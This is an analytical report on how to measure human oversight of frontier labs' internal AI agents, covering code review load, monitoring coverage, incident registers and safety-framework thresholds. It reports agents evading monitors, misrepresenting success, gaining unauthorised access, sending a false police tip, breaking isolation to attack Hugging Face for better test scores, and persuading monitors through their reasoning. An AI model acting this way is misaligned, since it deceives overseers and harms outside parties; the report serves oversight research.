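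Screen time is also an imperfect measure of attention. The software can't measure how hard someone is concentrating, and it misses work done away from the screen, such as when a researcher works out what is wrong with an experiment on the walk home. "Review time" can also mislead, because it often means the time from opening a review to finishing it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and their review time rose by 91%. If that review time includes the hours a change spent waiting in a queue, it could rise even while people read less.

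Software that reads a researcher's screen intrudes considerably on their privacy, because it will also pick up personal messages and complaints about managers. Staff who expect their employer to judge them on the results may leave a review window open while they do something else, which would make the data inaccurate. The company could reduce both problems by classifying activity on each person's own computer and collecting only weekly totals for each team, but it could then no longer check how long anyone spent on a particular risky change.

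### Defects that get past review

Hours of review matter only if the review catches mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore propose randomly sampling AI-written code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, the company records what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects, with their severity and the date someone found them. The dates show which defects were found after approval, meaning the review missed them.

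Suppose a company samples 1,000 changes. Reviewers read 400 closely and skim the other 600. Output then doubles, but the reviewers still have time to read only 400 closely.

| | Changes | Later defects | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: close review** | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| **Before: quick look** | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| **Before: total** | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| **After: close review** | 400 | 8 | 2% |
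| **After: quick look** | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| **After: total** | 2,000 | 88 | 4.4% |

Expected defects rise from 38 to 88, although the agents write code as well as before and the reviewers are just as careful. The overall defect rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points, which a manager could easily dismiss. To keep the rate at 3.8%, the company would need 800 close reviews.

This forecast assumes that the two groups of changes were equally risky before review, which is unlikely because sensible reviewers read the riskiest changes most closely. Suppose the 400 closely reviewed changes were so risky that a quick look would have left defects in 10% of them. Close review then prevented 32 defects (40 minus 8), whereas a comparison with the other group would suggest only 12 (20 minus 8). The forecast is also too low. When output doubles, another 400 risky changes get only a quick look, which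 adds 40 defects instead of 20. The total is 108, or 5.4%.

Close review can also look more effective than it is if reviewers read short, familiar changes closely and skim long ones because they are tiring. The company can compare changes of similar risk, but a better test is to randomly pick some changes due for a quick look and review them closely instead. It would be reckless to randomly pick risky changes due for close review and give them only a quick look.

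Small counts add further uncertainty. With 8 defects in 400 changes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%. People have also had less time to find defects in recent changes, so the company should count defects found within a fixed period after each change, such as the first 90 days.

People can also count only the defects they notice. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors. They also note that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that such defects may surface only long after publication. By then the result may have shaped the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that repairing a flaw that has entered a trained model means retraining the model, if anyone detects the flaw.

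Labelling the AI-written parts of a change would help reviewers as well as the people counting defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers find it hard to judge how closely to review a change when they don't know how much its author relied on AI.

### When review cannot keep up

In June 2026, Anthropic said that human code review had become a bottleneck, which is the clearest sign of strain from a frontier developer. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the rest too. The analysis covered a product, and mistakes in research code may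 be harder to recognise.

When review becomes a bottleneck, research slows down, but oversight stays the same as long as changes wait until someone has read them. The oversight gap grows if the company lets changes through with less review. A bottleneck alone therefore does not show that people are losing control.

One company outside AI development shows how this can happen. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before adding it to the shared code. After ten months, pull requests per active developer had roughly doubled.

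Because more people were also writing code, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Scaling these shares to an initial 1,000 pull requests gives a rough picture of the change:

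| Type of human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approval without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 110 | 990 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **3,100** |

People did more substantive reviews than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A company that tracked only the number of substantive reviews would have seen an improvement. Someone may still read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the data cannot show exactly how much attention was lost.

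He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that code would start failing as soon as people stopped reading it.

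It is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. The merge rate partly measures how strict the reviewers are, so lenient review would keep it high. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Although reverts fell as a share of pull requests, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues had no records of when each bug arose, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

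These measures would be weaker still inside a frontier developer. When researchers draw a mistaken conclusion about which training method works better, the company acts on it and nobody reverts it. A model that sabotaged research would also avoid causing the kind of failure that makes someone undo a change. Still, the company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target for output, and other organisations may protect review better.

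Data from open-source projects are mixed on how closely people review code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the share for human pull requests, about 14%. Maintainers had apparently learned to check agents' work. But Bodkin and colleagues, who studied more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

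Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two figures suggests that each person's code drew about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as many lines. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different groups of contributors, but it fits the pattern at the company He and colleagues describe, where reviewers kept up their effort but the amount of code grew faster.

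### Whether reviewers understand the work

None of these measures shows whether the person who approved a change understood it. Selsam wrote of his work at OpenAI, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. Heavy use of AI may therefore weaken the skills reviewers need.

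Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking the records of conversations between staff and agents for signs that staff understand the work. These signs include how precisely staff specify the work, how often they question the agent's choices, how long they inspect the results, and whether they correct the agent's documentation. Most of these measures are untried, and staff who know about them can easily fake them, for example by asking the agent a few extra questions.

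Bodkin and colleagues propose audits as a more direct measure. Auditors would choose a piece of research and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain, without help from AI, its design, its results and how it can fail. For each important aspect, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer, though nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work.

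If staff don't understand a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If the share is 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Seventeen audits would give only a loose estimate of the share, because they would usually find between one and eight failures if the share were a quarter. No frontier developer has yet tried the method, and two auditors might disagree about what counts as an adequate answer.

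### Employees with access to powerful models

Staff who fully understand the research can still misuse the models, so Delaney and colleagues ask companies to count how many employees and contractors can only send requests to a model, how many can train it further, and how many can reach its weights. The count should include people who can reach the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, because a company might otherwise forget to protect them. A separate count covers people who can use versions with fewer safeguards, such as the helpful-only models that testers need.

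Suppose 60 people have access to a helpful-only model, but only 10 used it in the past three months. The company could withdraw access from most of the other 50 with little disruption. If the number with access instead grew from 60 to 300 while the testing team stayed the same size, someone should ask what the new users were doing. These counts measure opportunity but not intent. They also don't account for the type of access, and one person with access to the weights may pose more risk than a thousand who can only send requests.

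Access logs can show who used which version, when and for what. Delaney and colleagues want companies to state whether they log every interaction and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns. But unusual patterns are hard to define when testers routinely ask for dangerous things as part of their job. If agents work under an employee's account, the log may not show whether the employee or an agent took an action.

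The company should record security violations whether or not anyone meant harm, because careless habits create openings that others can exploit. As with incident counts, a rise in recorded violations may only mean that the company is looking harder, and a company that reports none may not be looking at all. Delaney and colleagues also suggest reporting how many people the company flagged as possible concerns, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

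They recommend that most of this go to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the reporting on AI behaviour, which better suits a public summary. A description of how a company vets staff and monitors access would help an insider avoid detection. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which experts try to break into their systems. Even a count can be sensitive. If only 15 people can copy a model's weights, a foreign intelligence service that learns the number knows how few people it has to identify, and sites such as LinkedIn may help it find them.

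When companies keep information secret from the public, people have to rely on regulators having the skill to judge what they receive. Companies can still disclose the general strength of their defences without giving details. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic publicly stated in its February 2026 Risk Report that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

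## Logging what internal agents do and counting incidents

The detailed records that agents leave are useful only if someone reads them. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an early warning based on public materials, raised the concern that companies let their models write security-critical code and analyse safety tests largely without monitoring. It asked companies to at least log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on what they found.

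Anthropic and OpenAI now do much of this and have published some of the results. The company first logs an agent's work, usually as one transcript per session. An automated monitor reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones, people review some of the flags, and the company enters confirmed cases in an incident register. Each stage has its own indicators.

| Stage | Indicator | How it can mislead |
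|---|---|---|
| Log | Share of agent activity recorded | Leaves out systems that nobody connected to the log |
| Automated monitor | Shares checked before and after the action | Counts a check even if the monitor could not have recognised the problem |
| Flag | Flags per 1,000 transcripts | Falls when agents behave better, but also when monitors get worse |
| Human review | Share of flags a person reads, and the delay | Does not show whether reviewers judged the flags correctly |
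| Incident register | Confirmed incidents, by severity | Includes only what the earlier stages found |

Anthropic judges its monitoring by coverage, delay and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google DeepMind proposed measuring coverage, response time and the ability to detect misbehaviour. Anthropic's list has no measure of detection, and its other figures are hard to interpret without one.

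### Logging and checking

Full logging is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that it would be impractical for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool use of its agents. They add that checking a model's output in real time can raise the cost of running the model by over 20%. A frontier developer can afford to spend more on monitoring than a bank, but it also runs far more agents, so it has reason to check only a sample of the less risky work.

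Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal-only setting turned off the safety filters on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback and stopped the company from recording suspicious traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. This case involved contractors rather than agents, but the same fault in an agent log would be just as hard to spot, because a dashboard shows zero flags both when nothing is wrong and when recording is off. A company can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test case through every system and checking that it raises a flag.

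An online monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out, so it can prevent harm. An offline monitor reads the transcript afterwards and can look for patterns that develop slowly or across several agents, but its warnings may come too late to stop a bad change. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, describes how a monitor's risk score could arrive after staff had reviewed or merged the code. According to the same analysis, a new model behaves differently from the old one from the first day it is used, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them.

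### Anthropic's August figures

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an online monitor checks every action before it is carried out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is roughly 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. A separate offline system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious.

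People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today adds that the offline system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000. This implies that the system reads between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, and that people see about one in every one to two million of them.

These figures show that Anthropic has built a large monitoring system and that it rarely interrupts the agents. They do not show that the agents rarely misbehave, because a monitor that missed most bad actions would also block very few. If every block was justified and the monitor caught 83% of bad actions, agents attempted about 26,000 that month and the monitor missed about 4,000. If it caught 30%, they attempted about 71,000 and it missed about 50,000. If nine out of ten blocks were false alarms, these counts would be a tenth as large.

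The 83% comes from a related system, the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier (an automated filter) approves the agent's actions instead of a person. The security blog mbgsec (2026) reproduces the classifier's error rates. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary traffic. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

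Anthropic uses auto-mode classifiers on some of its own agents, but the classifiers' error rates probably do not apply to the August monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the monitor would have wrongly blocked about four million of a billion decisions, almost 200 times as many blocks as Anthropic reported. The monitor must therefore have blocked far less readily than the classifiers, or checked a different kind of traffic. If it blocked less readily, it probably also missed more of the actions it should have blocked.

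The number of cases that reach people is also ambiguous. Help Net Security's June article put it at roughly 30 summaries a week, so 50 may be an increase. But if 50 is as many as the reviewers have time for, it will stay at 50 however the agents behave. Anthropic could make the number more informative by reporting how many of the 50 were real problems. It could also have people read a random sample of the flags that automated review dismissed. If they read 300 and found three serious cases, there would probably be about 1,000 more among the other dismissed flags each week.

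Data from elsewhere suggest that misbehaviour may be more common than Anthropic's flag rate indicates. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, such as an agent falsely claiming that a review agent had approved its work. Each rate is at least ten times the share of transcripts that Anthropic's offline system flags. The comparison is loose because the sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, and because Zhang may have used a lower threshold for misbehaviour. Running the same test on a sample of Anthropic's transcripts would show how much of the difference is real.

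### Work outside the main platform

The claim that every action passes through a monitor applies to only one platform. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which uses data up to 15 July, states that most high-risk internal use takes place on monitored systems, but gives no percentage. Diario TI reports that for part of its traffic, the company reviewed only a 0.2% sample, and that its most serious known incidents occurred in that part.

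On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Sampling 0.2% of transcripts for review would leave an 82% chance of missing even an incident spread over 100 transcripts (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82).

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier to its own test environments that blocks attempts to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so an unknown portion is still not covered.

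After the July disclosure, Anthropic searched much further back. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review, at least about ten times the routine rate. Even so, the company found one January incident only in August. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Logs made both discoveries possible, but the delays were far too long for the monitoring to serve as a warning. A company should report its longest delays as well as its average, because an average in minutes can hide a few cases that took months.

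Outside reviewers have also found problems. METR's David Rein spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. He found that simple manipulation could deceive the monitors and that their coverage had gaps, one of which Anthropic closed within a day. In October, METR concluded that the risk from misalignment was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. Diario TI's summary mentions areas with reduced coverage and human review that ran days late.

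Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not retest the monitors. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing. Their criticisms are based on the company's own description, so they are hard to dismiss, but that description may omit other faults.

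### OpenAI's monitoring

In June, Help Net Security reported OpenAI's claim that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviewed it about 30 minutes after a session. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If both figures are shares of the same traffic, the unreviewed share may have been 100 times what OpenAI had claimed. The testers also found ways for an agent to delay or avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults.

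A company can check its monitoring coverage by comparing the monitors' records with an independent count, such as the number of requests handled by the servers that run the model. This is better than calculating coverage from the monitors' records alone, which can overlook traffic that never reached them. If the servers handled ten million requests and the monitors received nine million, the company knows that one million are missing, even if it does not yet know why.

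On 29 October, OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system with four layers. Probes check the model's internal computations for warning signs, and another AI model reads the conversation and the agent's written reasoning. An investigating agent then reconstructs suspicious cases, and for sensitive work the system also compares them with network records. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment with tools.

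According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges two limits on its alerts. Outside its most advanced training runs, alerts reach the responsible staff only during working hours, and alerts are switched off for internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI could therefore report nearly complete coverage of its coding agents without any alert about them reaching a person.

A monitor weaker than the agent it watches may fail to understand a sophisticated agent, while one as capable as the agent is more likely to understand it but may share its hidden aims, especially if the company trained both in the same way. Help Net Security describes OpenAI's monitor as a frontier reasoning model, while Anthropic uses monitors weaker than the models they watch. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) therefore want companies to show separately that their monitors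 cover all internal use, that they can detect misbehaviour and that people have good reason to trust them.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is a recorded case in which an AI system acted against its instructions or outside its authorised scope. This includes an agent deleting a database because it misread a request. The definition leaves out intent because intent is hard to establish and much of the harm is unintended. A Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and the company reports that most of the flagged events were misunderstandings or excessive zeal.

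Blocked attempts also belong in the register, but as a separate category. If a company counted only completed actions, a better online monitor would make the agents look better behaved even if they attempted the same things.

The register also needs a fixed unit. The July attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as about 700 because that many agents took part, or as more than 17,000 because Hugging Face reconstructed that many actions. None of these is wrong, but switching between them would make a trend meaningless. The simplest solution is to count linked actions as one incident and record its size. The entry should also include:

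- when the agent acted, when a monitor first flagged it, when a person first read the flag and when the company stopped it
- which model it was, with its permissions and safeguards at the time
- what its instructions allowed and what it did
- the harm, including harm to people outside the company
- whether a monitor, an employee, an outsider or a later search discovered the case
- whether the agent's written reasoning matched its actions
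- the likely cause, and what the company changed

Finding the cause of an incident can require an investigation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach is to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

A record of who discovered each incident helps show how well a company's monitoring works. If outsiders report four of ten incidents before the company's monitors do, the monitoring is weak, however much activity it covers. The record also matters because legal duties to report an incident generally start when the company knows about it, so a company that looks less carefully may have fewer incidents it is required to report.

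Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed as false alarms some correct warnings about flawed training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. The environments then stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Keeping dismissed warnings in the register, with the reason for each dismissal, would let someone else check a sample of them later.

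### Estimating the incidents nobody saw

The number of incidents in the register depends on how many the monitors catch:

estimated incidents = recorded incidents ÷ catch rate

If a company records 12 incidents in a month, there were probably about 20 if its monitors catch 60% of incidents, and about 40 if they catch 30%. In the second case, raising the catch rate to 60% would double the recorded number to 24, even though the agents behave as before. A manager judged on the recorded number therefore has a reason not to improve the monitors.

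To estimate what share of incidents the monitors catch, staff can plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among the ordinary ones and count how many are flagged. They can write these transcripts themselves, instruct a model to misbehave or reuse past incidents. If the monitors flag 30 of 50 planted transcripts, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. At those rates, 12 recorded incidents would imply a true total of roughly 17 to 26. The range would be wider if it also allowed for chance variation in how many real incidents the monitors caught.

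The planted cases also have to resemble real ones, which is harder when models recognise tests. A model that realises staff are testing it may behave well, leaving the monitor nothing to catch, or may carry out the requested sabotage without trying hard to hide it. The monitor, usually a language model too, may also be more suspicious of a transcript that looks artificial. Weak concealment or an artificial transcript could therefore make planted cases easier to catch than real ones. If the company caught 80% of planted cases but only 30% of real ones, and recorded 12 real incidents, it would estimate that 15 had occurred when there were 40.

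In one Anthropic experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that when they ran the company's routine training monitors over the records, the monitors marked 97% of the environments where the model cheated at least 1% of the time as significant or severe. The monitors can therefore recognise open cheating across many environments. But the model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned the cheating, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitors would catch a model whose reasoning didn't. Standard automated alignment tests scored the model much as they had before it learned to cheat.

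Past incidents are more realistic test cases than staged ones, but they include only misbehaviour that someone found. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts avoids that bias but works poorly for rare events. If people read 1,000 and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 150,000 cases in 50 million transcripts. A company can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the transcripts in which agents had dangerous permissions and by reporting a separate catch rate for each type of misbehaviour. A monitor may catch nearly every accidental deletion and almost no deliberate sabotage, and an average would hide this.

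### When written reasoning misleads

Monitors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely heavily on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a plan before any harm occurs and help people tell a mistake from a deliberate act. All three companies warn that it may become less useful. OpenAI believes models such as Astra have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

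An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it hides nothing. After an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. The agent's justification had apparently persuaded the monitor. This is one incident, and a higher flag rate is better only if the flagged actions deserved it. The analysis by Oxford and SaferAI found that people also tend to accept the explanation an agent attaches to its code.

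Anthropic's auto-mode classifier does not see the agent's own text, which makes it harder for the agent to persuade it to allow an action. But a monitor that cannot see the agent's reasoning also misses cases where the reasoning plainly reveals what the agent is doing. Running each check both with and without the reasoning would catch those cases and still provide a result that is harder for the agent to influence. If the two results disagreed more with each new model, staff would know that the reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide.

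Training can make the problem worse. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the evidence while behaving as before. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that configuration errors had caused it to train on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. How much of a model's training applied to its chain of thought is worth recording alongside the monitor's results, because it affects how much anyone should trust them.

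### What would have given warning of the Hugging Face attack

MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. On 10 July, an agent shared login details for Hugging Face on a message board the agents used among themselves. By 16:00 the next day, agents were running their own code on one of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

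A count of past incidents is a lagging indicator, so it would have given little warning of the attack. A search for malicious intent might have missed it too, and monitoring for cheating would have been more relevant. METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 were looking for the program that graded their test or for information about it. They were attacking another company to get a better score.

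The clearest early sign was communication between agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Even a single message would have shown that the isolation had failed, without anyone having to interpret the agents' reasoning or agree on a threshold. Diario TI reported that OpenAI's agents had been sharing security flaws weeks before the attack, which would have left ample time to respond.

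OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the records of the attack and said they would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is useful evidence that the logs contained signs of the attack before the breach, but weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next attack, because OpenAI expanded them after learning about this one. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen, and would also measure how many false alarms the same settings produce in an ordinary week.

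The 30 hours would also have helped only if someone had read the alert. The agents gained access on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts for work outside its most advanced training runs reach staff only in working hours. Staff would have had most of a day to stop the test if the alert had come on Friday morning, but they would not have seen a Friday evening alert until Monday 13 July, the last day of the attack.

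## Setting thresholds and deciding what they trigger

An alert or any other indicator is of little use if nobody has to act on it promptly. A threshold is a value or described situation at which a specified action is required. Frontier developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that state which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each threshold.

### Ability, use and effect

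A threshold can be based on what a model can do, how the company uses it, or the effects it has already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains all three kinds. Anthropic would treat research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is a test of ability, or if AI had doubled the pace of progress, which is a test of effect. A separate threshold for sabotage is based largely on use, and covers AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets.

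A threshold based on a model's ability can give the most warning, because the company can test the model before staff start using it. This works only if the tests are good and the model does not deliberately underperform. A model's use is easier to establish than its ability, because permission lists and agent logs record it, and the company can reverse that use by withdrawing a permission. Effects are the most direct evidence that research is changing, but by the time they appear, the company already has the models that caused them.

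The invented laboratory with 1,000 tasks a month could use one of each. It might test every new model before giving it access to the training cluster, review all permissions once AI completes 20% of tasks without intervention, and call in outside reviewers if its models start improving twice as fast as before. The third would show whether the first two had come too late.

### What the three developers have written down

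OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also set thresholds for AI research, each with two levels.

| Developer and level | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace the whole research staff, or the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation | Security research, full logging of critical work, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards, externally reviewed risk reports |
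| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
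| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Use of AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Security level 4, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

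The same speed-up can reach one developer's threshold but not another's. If every developer were progressing twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic is, Anthropic would be at its limit, while OpenAI would be at less than half the fivefold pace in its Critical level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling was "substantial". OpenAI's threshold triggers the strictest action, a halt, but also sets by far the highest limit on pace.

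OpenAI's automated research intern and its High level both describe an AI assistant for researchers, but OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can complete and High by how much it helps researchers. An assistant that completes a few days' work but needs constant correction might qualify as the intern without reaching High.

Anthropic's definition of doubling is the most exact of the three. In its example of an ordinary year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, AI that improved only the algorithms would have to triple the rate of algorithmic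 progress to double the overall rate.

The new pace must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index and the fastest past rate were 13, the threshold would be 26 points a year. This partly addresses METR's worry that progress before the acceleration was unusually slow.

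### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic appears to be the first of the three to declare that its AI-research threshold has been met. It did so while preparing to sell shares to the public, in an amended filing that Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates to 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress.

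Zinner also notes that Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later, the company added that this had happened before. That is a good reason to consider expectations when deciding whether a threshold has been met.

Expectations are harder for outsiders to check, however. The filing did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its models as of 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

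The declaration triggered fewer new actions than a reader might expect. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed another goal on 6 October, an automated system for finding ways around its filters for biological weapons. It compared the system with outside testers who had competed for rewards between 20 April and 11 September. A company should finish slow work before it reaches a threshold, but doing so leaves less evidence that crossing the threshold changed anything.

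It is unclear whether the policy's outside review requirement now applies. Review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI-research threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of a trend, without naming a current model that had crossed it, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic promised further reports in the filing and was still "evaluating the implications".

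UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. The company was considering changing its policy to keep people in control of that work.

### What changed about pausing

Until February 2026, crossing a threshold could oblige Anthropic to stop training or deploying a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that general commitment with two lists: measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

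At the AI-research threshold, the industry list is much more demanding than Anthropic's own. Under it, a developer would need a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND's security level 4, which is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. The developer would also have to show that no insider, including its chief executive, could use the models for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's list includes useful work towards these goals, but the company can complete it without reaching them.

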